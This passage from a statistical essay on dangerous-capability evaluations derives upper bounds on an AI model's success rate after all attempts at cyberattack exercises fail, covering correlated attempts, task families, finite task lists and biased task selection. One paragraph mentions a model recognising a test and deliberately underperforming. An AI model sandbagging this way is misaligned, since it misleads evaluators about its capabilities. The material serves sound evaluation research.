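| --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts were independent | 0.30% | 11.3% |
| A tool was broken for 5 of the 25 rounds | 0.37% | 13.9% |
| One task was impossible to complete throughout | 2.8% | no bound |
| The 25 answers to each task were copies of one answer | 7.2% | 95% |
| A tool that every task needs was broken throughout | no bound | no bound |

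A single impossible task distorts the average more than a fault that spoils a fifth of all attempts. If the task had been solvable, the model might have solved it every time, which alone would put the average at 1/40, or 2.5%. Copied answers reduce the evidence to 40 observations, even though the conclusion covers only the tested tasks. The background section gave the same figure for a different reason.

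The problem in the last row also limits what more attempts can establish. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a fault made success impossible for the whole evaluation. The chance that every attempt fails then never drops below 2%, and 1,000 failures give a 95% bound of 0.35% instead of 0.30%. If the chance of such a fault is 5% or more, no number of failures gives a 95% bound. An evaluator who isn't 95% sure that the test was working should therefore spend time checking it rather than running more attempts.

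A bad prompt is harder to classify. If the claim names the prompt, the prompt is part of the setup, p is low for that setup, and the bound is correct. The bound becomes misleading when readers take the result to cover any reasonable prompt, because all 25 attempts depend on one choice of wording. Using five wordings with five attempts each would make the average more representative, but the bound for any one wording of a given task would loosen to 45%.

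Scoring can also link attempts that were independent when the tested model made them. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes language models that grade several answers in one batch, using a statistical model in which each verdict depends on earlier ones. On 100 new batches, the statistical model's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies with which one verdict followed another. An evaluator can avoid this particular link by having the AI judge grade each attempt in a separate request.

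### Looking for shared faults

If the model has solved some tasks, the outcomes can reveal a fault. Zhou and colleagues compared pass rates across their five numbered runs and found gaps of at most 0.8 percentage points with one prompt and 1.4 with the other, no more than chance would produce. A temporary fault might also make neighbouring runs agree more often than distant ones, but on problems with mixed results, they found that neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and the others 51.9%.

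Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these checks would miss two problems. The numbers were only labels on requests that the provider processed in an unknown order, so the checks would not have detected a slow change over several hours. A stored answer that the provider returned all five times would also have passed both checks. The only sign would be W near zero and ρ near 1, which would also occur in a task set with no tasks of middling difficulty. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the requests, and say that they did neither.

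Running the whole test again in a separate session catches some of what they missed. Given the within-task variation in Nguyen's data, the difference between two session totals should have a standard deviation of about 1.44 percentage points. The actual difference was 6 runs out of 512, or 1.17 points, which is 0.8 standard deviations. On another set of 48 tasks, the agent succeeded in 19, 21 and 20 of 96 runs in three sessions, and the predicted standard deviation of each total was 2.0 runs. A tool that failed for much of one session would probably have produced a larger gap. But there were only a few sessions, and a fault present in all of them would have left the totals just as close.

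None of these comparisons works when all 1,000 runs failed, because every run, session and task has the same score, so the evaluator has to look at something other than scores. Transcripts help most with detecting copied answers. At ordinary sampling settings, 25 long attempts at a task should differ in wording, and identical ones suggest a cache. Tool logs show whether commands returned results or errors.

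To detect faults that affect a whole session, the evaluator can mix in a few control tasks that need the same tools and the model is known to solve almost every time. This applies Kaur's positive control within each session instead of once per test. If the model fails the controls, the evaluator should discard that session's failures and rerun the session. Running the attempts in rounds, so that every session includes every task, limits the loss. Losing a session of five rounds still leaves 20 attempts at each task, whereas running the tasks one after another would have lost eight tasks completely.

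Control tasks can't reveal a fault in the environment of a single task, such as a missing file or a scoring script that rejects correct answers. The evaluator can find such faults by submitting a known correct solution in each of the 40 environments and checking that it scores as a success.

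## Calculating a bound for a wider population of tasks

When a claim is about a population of tasks, the choice of tasks adds to the uncertainty of the score. The simplest case is a random draw of K tasks from a collection so large that removing them makes no difference.

### The variance with tasks drawn at random

The model's observed success rate on one task is the task's p plus an error that comes from having only n attempts. Across randomly drawn tasks, p has variance B. The error has variance p(1 − p)/n at a given task, which averages W/n over tasks. Because the error is zero on average whatever p is, the two variances add, and the observed success rates vary from task to task with variance B + W/n. The score is the average over K independently drawn tasks, so

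variance of the score = B/K + W/(Kn).

The pooled formula gives (B + W)/(Kn). Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = (nB + W) / (B + W) = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Although attempts at a fixed task are independent, attempts at the same task are correlated when that task is drawn at random. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) trace this correlation to the draw of the task in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Two attempts at the same randomly drawn task share one unknown p, so their outcomes have a covariance of B. A success on the first attempt suggests that the evaluator drew an easy task, so a second success is more likely.

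More attempts per task shrink only W/(Kn). The earlier example model, which solves 10 of the 40 tasks 80% of the time and never solves the other 30, has B = 0.12 and W = 0.04. For the population, its score has a standard error of 6.32 percentage points with one attempt per task, 5.51 points with 25, and 5.48 points with an unlimited number. (For the 40 tasks alone, the standard error with 25 attempts per task was 0.63 points.) The effective sample size, Kn/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), likewise approaches a limit of K/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.7, the 40 tasks are equivalent to at most 57 independent observations, and 25 attempts per task are enough to reach 56.

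Milletarì and Kundu show that ignoring the task structure can make the standard error much too small. They simulated 20 tasks, with success probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 attempts at each. Pooling the attempts gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while grouping them by task gave 7.3 points from the same outcomes. When they extended the simulation to 100 attempts per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, although the evaluator had still seen only 20 tasks.

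If the model has solved some tasks, the evaluator can estimate the population variance without separating B from W, because the observed success rates have variance B + W/n. The standard deviation of these rates divided by √K is the simple standard error that Miller recommends. The same formula works with a single attempt per task, when B and W can't be separated.

### What five runs bought on 99 programming problems

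The programming study by Zhou and colleagues is a good test of these formulas because it measured both variances for 16 models, running each model five times on the same 99 LeetCode problems. The summary figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent. The median ρ across the other 14 was 0.744 with the more detailed of the two prompts.

For new problems, that value predicts an interval √(1 + 4 × 0.744), or 1.99, times as wide as the pooled one. This is close to the measured median of 2.05, and the ratio for individual models ranged only from 1.94 to 2.22. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the pooled interval was too wide by a median factor of 1.96, and this factor varied much more across models, from 1.55 to 4.50. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, passed 59.6% of its runs. Its pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1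 points wide for the 99.

In simulations using the variances estimated for three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the population average only 60% to 72% of the time. An interval computed by resampling problems and then runs contained it about 95% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to distinguish.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated a ceiling on what repetition can achieve. With one run per problem the variance is (B + W)/K, and with infinitely many it is B/K, so repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most

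(B + W)/B = 1 + W/B = 1/ρ.

The median ceiling was 1.34. Since the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the most variable output, had a ceiling of 1.71, so its interval would narrow by 23%. Qwen-Turbo nearly always passed all five runs of a task or failed all five, so its ceiling was 1.05 and repetition would barely narrow its interval. At five runs, randomness between runs accounted for a median of only 6.4% of the variance of the score.

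Zhou and colleagues warn against applying these figures to other tests, because their problems were not a random sample and their sampling temperature was low. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, measured a lower correlation of ρ = 0.48 in its pilot. At that value, the ceiling is 2.1 and unlimited attempts would narrow an interval by 31%. This gain is more useful, but the choice of tasks would still account for nearly half of the variance of a single-attempt score.

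### No successes and no assumption about the tasks

When all 1,000 attempts fail, the simple and fixed-task standard errors are both zero. Resampling the tasks doesn't help. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) notes that a bootstrap of all zeros gives an interval with no width and "does not establish zero population risk". Even when some attempts succeed, intervals based on a normal approximation are unreliable for 40 tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that these intervals usually understate the uncertainty by a lot on small benchmarks.

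The evaluator again has to start from the probability that all the attempts fail. For a task drawn at random, the probability that all n attempts fail is Q, the average of (1 − p)^n over the population. The K tasks are drawn independently, so the probability that every attempt on every task fails is Q^K.

Since 1 − p lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power can only make it smaller, so (1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − p for every task. Averaging both sides over the population gives Q ≤ 1 − μ, where μ is now the population's average success probability. Therefore

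chance of total failure ≤ (1 − μ)^K.

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives the upper bound

μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

For K = 40 this is 7.2%, slightly below the 7.5% from the rule of three. The proof uses nothing about how tasks differ, only that the evaluator drew them at random and that attempts at a fixed task are independent. In fact it doesn't need the second condition. The chance that all n attempts at a task fail can't exceed the chance that the first one fails, even if the attempts share a broken tool or are copies of one answer. (The fault must not reach across tasks, and p must describe the setup as it actually ran.)

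The bound does not depend on the number of attempts per task, so the evaluator would have got the same 7.2% from one attempt at each task. A tighter bound is impossible without an assumption, because the model might always solve 7.2% of the tasks in the population and never solve the rest. In that case, 40 randomly drawn tasks have a 5% chance of including none that the model can solve, and the other 24 attempts at each task only repeat the result of the first.

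At the other extreme, every task in the population has the same p. The chance of total failure is then (1 − μ)^(Kn), and the bound is 0.30%, the same as for the 40 tasks alone. The average of (1 − p)^n can therefore be far below the average of 1 − p. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) uses the same kind of inequality to limit what a fixed number of attempts can show about a larger number of attempts.

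Similar bounds can be calculated when the model solved some of the tasks. A crude but valid method is to count the tasks that the model solved at least once and apply the exact binomial bound to that count. If there is one such task out of 40, the upper bound on the population average is about 11%, however often the model solved that task. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) gives a bound that uses the actual success rates and holds for independent observations from any distribution between 0 and 1. For 40 observations of zero, this bound is again 7.2%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 19.4%.

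### Assuming a value for the correlation

An evaluator may think 7.2% is too pessimistic, because few real models either always solve or never solve each task. The evaluator could instead borrow a value of ρ from other tests. With ρ = 0.7, close to the median for the programming problems, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.7 = 17.8 and the effective sample size is 1,000/17.8 = 56.2. Replacing K with 56.2 gives an upper bound of 5.2%.

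Survey statisticians use the same method. *On Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion* reports that Korn and Graubard recommended it in 1998 for complex surveys, with a further adjustment, but that later work found their intervals can contain the true value too rarely when the sample is small or the proportion is extreme. Both conditions apply to a result of zero successes on 40 tasks.

Kaur objects to the recipe on principle. The exact binomial formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and 56.2 is only a number that would give the right variance. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which p varies over the population according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. A beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b, with

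μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

At ρ = 0.7, a + b is 0.43. The chance that a randomly drawn task produces n failures is the product of

(b + j)/(a + b + j) for j = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

Setting the 40th power of this product to 5%, with n = 25, gives μ = 3.1%. Both methods use the same data and the same ρ, but one bound is about two thirds higher than the other.

They differ because ρ describes a variance, while the chance of seeing no successes depends on Q, the average of (1 − p)^25, which the variance alone doesn't determine. For total failure to have a 5% chance, Q must be 92.8%, so 7.2% of tasks in the population would produce at least one success in 25 attempts. The bound on μ then depends on how often the model solves those tasks. Under the beta distribution, it solves them about 42% of the time on average, because many of them have a middling or low p. Multiplying 7.2% by 42% gives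 about 3.0%, which is nearly all of the 3.1%.

Other populations with ρ = 0.7 give other answers:

| Population, with ρ = 0.7 | 95% upper bound on μ |
| --- | --- |
| The model solves some tasks about 72% of the time and the rest never | 5.2% |
| p follows a beta distribution | 3.1% |
| The model always solves 0.6% of tasks, and solves every other task 0.27% of the time | 0.9% |

No population with ρ = 0.7 gives a bound above the 5.2% in the first row. The chance of at least one success at a task is

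1 − (1 − p)^n = p × [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n − 1)].

The sum in brackets is a convex function of p, so by Jensen's inequality, for a given μ and ρ, the average of this chance is smallest when all the tasks that the model can solve have the same p. Such a population is the most likely to produce total failure. The design-effect recipe therefore almost exactly matches the worst case here (5.19% against 5.16%), but its derivation doesn't guarantee this. It is a rule of thumb that turns out to be cautious in this example. The beta-binomial bound has a stronger theoretical basis but is less cautious.

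Some evidence supports the beta shape. Zhou and colleagues fitted beta distributions to half of their problems and predicted how many of the other half a model would pass in all five runs. Averaged over 50 random splits, the predictions were off by only 1.6 points. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that adding a beta-binomial component to a model of agent ability and task difficulty markedly improved its fit to results on a mathematics competition and an agent benchmark. But in the programming study the models passed between 31% and 87% of their runs. A curve that fits such results may be wrong for a population in which successes are rare, and 1,000 failures can't show whether it is.

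Plant pathologists have the same difficulty when they inspect several leaves on each of many plants and find no disease. Madden's *Plant-Disease Incidence* (1996) covers confidence intervals for this case. In later work on cluster sampling, Madden and Hughes (1999) describe inspecting several individuals per sampling unit as the way to find out whether a binomial or a beta-binomial distribution fits, but this works only if some of the individuals are diseased.

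The value of ρ is as hard to justify as the shape. If an attempt at a randomly drawn task succeeds, a second attempt at that task succeeds with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)μ, which is close to ρ when μ is small. Choosing ρ = 0.7 therefore means assuming that the model could repeat about 70% of its successes. An evaluator who expects a barely capable model to succeed only by luck might prefer ρ = 0.1, which would lower the worst-case bound to 0.8%. One who thinks that a model with the right knowledge would succeed every time should use ρ = 1, which gives 7.2% again. Evaluators can't tell from the failures which value is right, so they should rely on 7.2% and report any smaller bound with the assumption behind it.

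### The share of tasks the model can do

An average of 7.2% could mean that the model always solves a few tasks or sometimes solves many. For a dangerous capability, this difference can matter more than the average, so the evaluator may want to bound the share of the population's tasks that the model can solve.

The answer depends on what "can do" means. If it means any p above zero, no number of failures gives an upper bound below 100%, because every task in the population could have a p of one in a billion. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, concludes that the data support only lower bounds on the share of tasks an agent can do in this sense. In Nguyen's experiments, two modified agents made 664 further runs on the 83 tasks that the original agent had never solved, and succeeded in 10 runs across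 7 tasks. Nguyen doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, since tasks with a low p would produce a few anyway.

A threshold makes the question answerable. Say that the model can do a task if p is at least g, and let S be the share of such tasks. A task at or above the threshold produces n failures with probability at most (1 − g)^n, and any other task with probability at most 1. The chance that a randomly drawn task produces only failures is therefore at most

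1 − S × [1 − (1 − g)^n].

Setting the Kth power of this to 5% gives

S ≤ [1 − 0.05^(1/K)] / [1 − (1 − g)^n].

The numerator is the earlier 7.2%, and the denominator is the chance of at least one success in n attempts at a task whose success rate is exactly the threshold g. With g = 10% and n = 25, that chance is 92.8%, so the model may be able to do up to 7.8% of the population. With g = 1%, the chance falls to 22% and the bound rises to 32%. The bound reaches 100% at a threshold of about 0.3%, consistent with the earlier result that 1,000 failures are compatible with every task having p = 0.3%.

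Repeated attempts are worth more here than they are for the average:

| Attempts at each of the 40 tasks | Bound on μ, no assumption | Bound on μ, design effect with ρ = 0.7 | Bound on the share with p ≥ 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 72% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 5.5% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 25 | 7.2% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 7.2% | 5.2% | 7.3% |

With a single attempt per task, the evaluator can learn very little about how many tasks the model solves one time in ten. Most of the improvement comes in the first ten attempts. After 25 attempts per task, the evaluator would have noticed nearly every such task among the 40, and the remaining uncertainty is about tasks outside the sample.

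The evaluator can also get such a bound in two steps. The first bounds p for each of the 40 tested tasks, and the second bounds the share of the population that could lie above that value if no task in the sample does. Either step can go wrong, so the two must share the permitted 5% chance of error. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits its error this way to guarantee a trained agent's performance on unseen tasks. If the evaluator allows 2.5% for each step, the first gives p below 13.7% for all 40 tasks, and the second gives at most 8.8% of the population above 13.7%. The direct formula gives 7.4% for the same threshold. The two-step method is more useful after a few successes, when the direct formula no longer applies.

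Ye's method also handles successes. In simulations of a much larger test, with 1,000 problems and 128 attempts at each, Ye used it to estimate a smoothed version of the share of solvable problems. The median width of the 95% interval was 6.0 percentage points for the problems in the test and 15.1 points for the population they were drawn from.

### Task families

So far each task has been a separate draw from the population. But evaluators often collect tasks in groups, for example by writing five variants of one exercise or taking several challenges from one competition. A task family is a group of tasks that share a source, template or required skill, so their success probabilities are related. If a model lacks the skill a family requires, it will probably fail every task in the family, much as it fails every attempt at a task that is too hard.

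Families add a level to the variance. Split B into A, the variance between family averages, and C, the average variance between tasks of the same family. With G families, V tasks from each and n attempts at each task,

variance of the score = A/G + C/(GV) + W/(GVn).

Adding attempts reduces only the last term, and adding tasks from the same families reduces only the last two. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests a model on 2,000 questions in each language, with 20 versions of each of 100 templates for school mathematics problems. The standard error of the model's score in one language is still 2.29 points. Most of that error comes from differences between templates, so halving it would take roughly 400 templates.

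The size of the effect depends on how similar the tasks in a family are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* reports a correlation of about 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template. The score on a 100-problem test had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem had its own template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second design, an interval calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

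Among 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, by contrast, the median correlation within a repository was 0.034, and much of that came from differences in difficulty. A sample of 40 tasks from two repositories was still as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random. An evaluator therefore can't assume that tasks are strongly correlated whenever they share a label.

Suppose the 40 tasks in the running example are five variants of each of eight exercises. If the variants were as similar as problems from one template, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4. The 40 tasks would then count as about 10 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the population's average would be about 26% instead of 7.2%. With the correlation found within repositories, the 40 tasks would count as about 35, and the bound would be 8.2%. These figures are rules of thumb, for the same reason as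 before.

A bound without assumptions exists here too. All the attempts in a family fail with a probability no higher than the chance that one attempt at one of its tasks fails, so the earlier proof goes through with families in place of tasks:

μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/G).

For eight families, the bound is 31%. This assumes that the evaluator drew the families at random from a wider set and the tasks at random within each family, and that μ gives every family equal weight. With 20 families of two tasks each, the bound would be 14%.

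Some developers of cyber benchmarks already count this way. *RangeFactory* (2026) builds practice networks for testing whether AI agents can carry out multi-step attacks. Its 1,148 test instances are 287 attack chains, each placed in four contexts, so its intervals treat only the chains as independent. This gives a margin of ±8 percentage points, compared with ±4 if all 1,148 instances were independent. The wider margin leaves the order of neighbouring models in the ranking uncertain.

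An evaluator with few task families can't fix the problem afterwards from the test data alone. *How Many Sources* also tested resampling whole repositories, the standard remedy for grouped data. With 40 tasks from two repositories, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With 40 tasks from one repository, they never did, because every resample was the same repository. Widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark brought coverage back to about 95%. When a system fails every task, such outside data are the only statistical source for the correlation.

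### A finite list of tasks

The fixed-task and population calculations are the two ends of one formula. Suppose the conclusion is about a list of M tasks, from which the evaluator draws K at random without repeats, and let f = K/M be the fraction tested. Every task the evaluator draws is one fewer that could still hold a surprise, so the first term of the variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − f:

variance of the score = (1 − f)B/K + W/(Kn).

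(Strictly, B here is the variance over the list computed with M − 1 in the denominator.) The second term doesn't change, because testing a task 25 times leaves its p uncertain even when no other tasks exist. Dividing by the pooled variance gives

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ − fnρ.

This formula gives the population design effect at f = 0 and the fixed-task design effect, 1 − ρ, at f = 1. For values of f in between, it gives the weighted average of the two that Abadie and colleagues describe. With n = 25 and ρ = 0.7, the design effect falls linearly from 17.8 at f = 0 to 9.05 at f = 0.5 and 0.3 at f = 1.

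The pooled interval is correct when the design effect equals 1, which happens when the tested fraction of the list, f, equals (n − 1)/n, whatever the value of ρ. With 25 attempts per task, that fraction is 96%, so pooling 1,000 attempts at 40 tasks is about right only for a list of 42 tasks. With five runs per problem, as in the programming study, pooling would be right if the evaluator had tested 80% of the list.

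After 1,000 failures, the length of the list also limits how many tasks the model could always solve. If there are s of these on the list, the chance that a random draw of K tasks misses them all is

(M − K)/M × (M − K − 1)/(M − 1) × …, with s factors.

The evaluator can rule out every s for which this is below 5%. For 40 tested tasks the results are:

| Length of the list | Design effect at ρ = 0.7 | Most tasks that the model could always solve |
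| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 17.8 | 7.2% of them |
| 400 | 16.1 | 27 (6.8%) |
| 80 | 9.05 | 4 (5.0%) |
| 60 | 6.1 | 2 (3.3%) |
| 42 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0 |

The bound for a list of 400 is almost as bad as the bound for an endless list. The correction matters once the evaluator has tested a sizeable fraction of the list. For the software tasks, *How Many Sources* found that predictions without the correction overstated the relative spread of scores by 25% to 35%, because the designs used a large share of the few repositories available. Scores from five tasks in each of eight repositories, out of ten that were large enough, varied slightly less than scores from 40 tasks picked at random.

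If the 40 tasks come from a bank of 80 exercises, the failures show with 95% confidence that the bank contains at most four exercises the model can always solve. For exercises that somebody might write next year, f is zero again.

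## Checking whether the tested tasks can represent the population

The 7.2% bound assumes that the evaluator drew the 40 tasks at random from a defined population. Evaluators rarely do this. They write the tasks themselves, or pick them from competitions and public benchmarks, and keep the ones that run reliably. The formula gives 7.2% however the tasks were chosen, so a reviewer has to check separately whether they can represent the population named in the claim.

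### What the design effect means for hand-picked tasks

The calculation still makes sense if the selection process defines the population. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe benchmark questions as draws from an implicit distribution that the curators control by choosing the questions. On this view, the population is every task that the same people might have produced under the same instructions. The design effect then accounts for chance in which of those tasks they produced. The bound means that the model's average success rate on tasks this team would write is at most 7.2%.

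Few readers want to know about the tasks one team would write. Even a claim about that population needs independent draws, and authors remember what they have already written, which can influence what they write next. The formula overstates the uncertainty when an author deliberately spreads the tasks over many topics and understates it when an author writes variations on a favourite idea.

Test writers also choose how each question is worded. Jo and Wilson point out that a benchmark normally contains one manually written version of each question, although wording systematically affects language models' responses.

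The 40 tasks may even form a single task family without anyone noticing. In one theory of testing that Jo and Wilson list, a test-taker who lacks even one of the skills a task requires will fail it, apart from lucky guesses. If every task requires the model to operate a debugger, and it can't, the 1,000 failures are no evidence about attacks that don't need a debugger.

### Psychologists and their words

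Psychologists have argued for half a century about a similar problem, where the tasks are words and the attempts are people. They already accounted for the correlation between measurements of the same participant.

In 1973, as Barr, Levy and colleagues recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), Herbert Clark argued that the words in an experiment need the same care as the participants. Suppose a researcher times people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and every participant sees the same 40 words. Suppose also that nouns and verbs take equally long on average, but that individual words differ, with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. The gap between the two sets of words then has a standard deviation of

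30 × √(2/20) ≈ 9.5 milliseconds,

however many people take part. With enough participants, the researcher will find a highly significant difference between these nouns and these verbs, and may report it as a fact about English. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. His remedy was a test that treats both the participants and the words as random samples.

In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for only one of the two sources of variation gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. Clark's test, by contrast, was very conservative when the words differed little from one another.

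Critics replied that researchers choose words carefully rather than at random, often so that differences between them cancel. In a matched design, each noun might have a verb of the same length and frequency as its partner. In a counterbalanced design, every word appears in both conditions, with different participants, so a hard word slows responses in both conditions equally. Raaijmakers et al. (1999) argue in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that the traditional test, which treats only participants as a sample, is correct for such designs. They also found that many psychologists had misunderstood Clark. These psychologists ran one analysis by participants and another by words, and trusted any result that was significant in both, which Clark had never recommended.

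A follow-up paper, *A further look at the "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), considers the harder case where only some of the words respond to the treatment. Counterbalancing cancels a word's general difficulty but not its response to the treatment, so the choice of words can matter again for a claim about the language. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, makes the broader objection that restricting which words can enter an experiment also restricts the conclusion to that pool of words.

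For capability tests, the critics' point about matching is useful mainly for comparing models. If an evaluator runs two models on the same tasks, much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. It doesn't cancel in an inability argument, which depends on how often one model succeeds. Clark is therefore right about inability arguments, because extra attempts at the same tasks can't make up for unseen tasks. But the critics are right that treating the tasks as a random sample in the analysis doesn't make them one.

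Clark also described a design that avoids the problem by giving each participant a different random sample of words. For an AI test, this would mean one attempt at each of 1,000 freshly drawn tasks. The pooled bound of 0.30% would then be correct for the population. The evaluator would still need a population to draw from, and a program that fills in a few templates would provide only a narrow one.

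### A bridge with two spans

The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey explained in 1956 why a formula can't settle such arguments. In *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica quotes their example of a geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly. Statistics can support a conclusion about that race. The geneticist will usually extend the conclusion to the whole species or even to other insects, often wisely, but doing so depends on knowledge of biology.

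Cornfield and Tukey compared this to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. A statistical span runs from the near bank to the island, and a subject-matter span runs from the island to the far bank. A researcher can move the island by changing the study. They warned that people who work on the statistical span easily forget the subject-matter span, which usually gets stronger only when the science improves. They thought it was often worth moving the island towards the far bank, especially if the subject-matter span is weak, even though this weakens the statistical span.

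In the running example, the evaluator has 1,000 failures and wants to draw a conclusion about threat-relevant tasks. Statistics can support a fixed-task claim with a bound of 0.30%. The bound rises to 7.2% for a claim about the tasks this team would write, but that claim leaves less of the inference to be justified by knowledge of cyberattacks. The evaluator could reduce that remainder further by replacing the 40 short exercises with 12 long ones on realistic company networks. If the model failed all of those, the bound would be 22%, but the argument would depend less on the assumption that short exercises predict real attacks. Whether this is a good trade depends on how badly short exercises predict real attacks, which cyberattack experts would have to judge.

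The evaluator can make a short inference with high confidence or a long one with low confidence. Either can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. Tukey's *Unsolved Problems of Experimental Statistics* (1954) includes among its general principles that different ends require different means, and that it doesn't pay a statistician "to fool either himself or his clients." A developer who offers the 0.30% as evidence about real attacks is drawing the conclusion of the long inference while claiming the confidence of the short one.

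A comment on Jessica's post describes how some psychologists switched between the two inferences. They generalized broadly from small experiments, then stressed the original study's narrow conditions when a replication failed. A developer could do much the same by announcing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, then, after the model helps with one, pointing out that the test covered only 40 exercises.

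Another commenter doubts that the two spans are so separate, because subject knowledge enters most statistical analyses from the start. This seems right for capability tests, since the evaluator needs to know about attacks even to decide whether two exercises are separate tasks or variants of one.

### When the selection is biased

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni reopened the debate with *The generalizability crisis*, a paper that urged researchers to treat many more features of their experiments as random samples. One objection, made in a reply to the paper, was that this does not help if the selection is biased. A random-effects model, which treats the stimuli as random draws, uses the chosen stimuli to estimate how much stimuli vary in the population. If the researchers chose stimuli that are similar to each other, the estimate is too low.

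Suppose, for example, that the success probabilities in a population are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the evaluator includes only tasks with probabilities below 0.2. With 40 tasks and very many attempts at each, the usual population formula gives about 10%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. This interval misses the population average, which is 50%. It is also only a fifth as wide as it would be for a random sample, and the evaluator could not detect the problem from the outcomes.

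The evaluator can, however, work out how much bias would undermine the conclusion. Let w be a task's relative chance of entering the test, and suppose that the smallest w in the population is at least r times the largest. Let m be the average success probability of the tasks that the process tends to select, and μ the average for the whole population. Then

μ/(1 − μ) ≤ (1/r) × m/(1 − m).

To see why, write m/(1 − m) as the population average of w × p divided by the population average of w × (1 − p). The top is at least the smallest w times μ, and the bottom is at most the largest w times 1 − μ. If the selected tasks are independent draws from this process, 1,000 failures on 40 tasks put m at 7.2% or less, which gives these bounds:

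| Chance of selecting the least likely task, relative to the most likely | 95% upper bound on μ |
| --- | --- |
| Equal | 7.2% |
| Half | 13.5% |
| A quarter | 23.7% |
| A tenth | 43.7% |
| Zero | no bound |

Testing more tasks can compensate for uneven selection if every task had some chance of being selected. With 400 tasks instead of 40, and no successes, the bound in the fourth row would fall to 7.0%. But if the process could never have selected some kinds of task, testing more tasks of other kinds doesn't help.

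AI tests exclude some kinds of task because those tasks are hard to score. In a capture-the-flag exercise, software can check whether the model has found the hidden text, but it can't easily check whether a model has chosen a good victim or would stay unnoticed for weeks. This selection could bias the result in either direction. Developers train models on many tasks that software can score, so models may be unusually good at these, which would make their failures stronger evidence that they lack the ability. But an exercise that gives no credit for partial progress can miss abilities that would help a human attacker.

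Public tasks cause a different problem, because the training data may contain their solutions. A success is hard to interpret, since the model may have remembered the answer. A failure is, if anything, better evidence of inability than a failure on a new task, unless the model recognizes the test and underperforms on purpose. Evaluators should be careful about removing public tasks after seeing the results. If they treat the solved tasks as contaminated and drop them, the only public tasks left will be ones the model failed.

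Developers who want to make an inability argument also have an incentive to pick tasks that the model fails. Suppose the team wrote 60 tasks, tried the model on each, and dropped the 20 it solved. The 1,000 failures on the other 40 would look the same as those in the running example, although the model had solved a third of the original tasks. The team may not have meant to mislead anyone, because test authors often remove tasks that current models solve to keep a benchmark difficult. Computer makers once had a similar interest in benchmark results. Another reader of Jessica's post recalls that people generalized too much from a few early benchmarks, some of which were little like real applications, and that improving the collections took a lot of work.

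### Weighting the kinds of task

Even without any bias against solvable tasks, a test can contain too many tasks of one kind. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou et al., 2024) gave early evidence that this affects AI results. Averaging a model's scores over all prompts assumes the prompts are a random sample from some real distribution. Siska and colleagues say this assumption is generally false, and that the right distribution depends on how people will use the model. They found that models' results on different prompts were correlated in non-random ways, partly because some prompts had similar meanings and partly because language models share certain weaknesses. Allowing for these correlations changed the ranking of models on major benchmarks.

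If every attempt fails, no choice of weights can change the score, but weights can still change the bound. Suppose that experts define the population as four kinds of exercise, all equally important, and that the evaluator drew the tasks for each kind at random. The 40 tasks turn out to be very uneven:

| Kind of exercise | Tasks tested, all failed | 95% upper bound on average success for this kind |
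| --- | --- | --- |
| Web applications | 25 | 11.3% |
| Cryptography | 9 | 28.3% |
| Reverse engineering | 4 | 52.7% |
| Network intrusion | 2 | 77.6% |

In the worst case, the model can solve tasks only of the two kinds with the fewest tests. It could solve 62% of network intrusion tasks and 24% of reverse engineering tasks and still have a 5% chance of failing all 40 tested tasks. The upper bound for the population is therefore its average over the four kinds, 21%. If the evaluator had tested ten tasks of each kind, the bound would be 7.2%.

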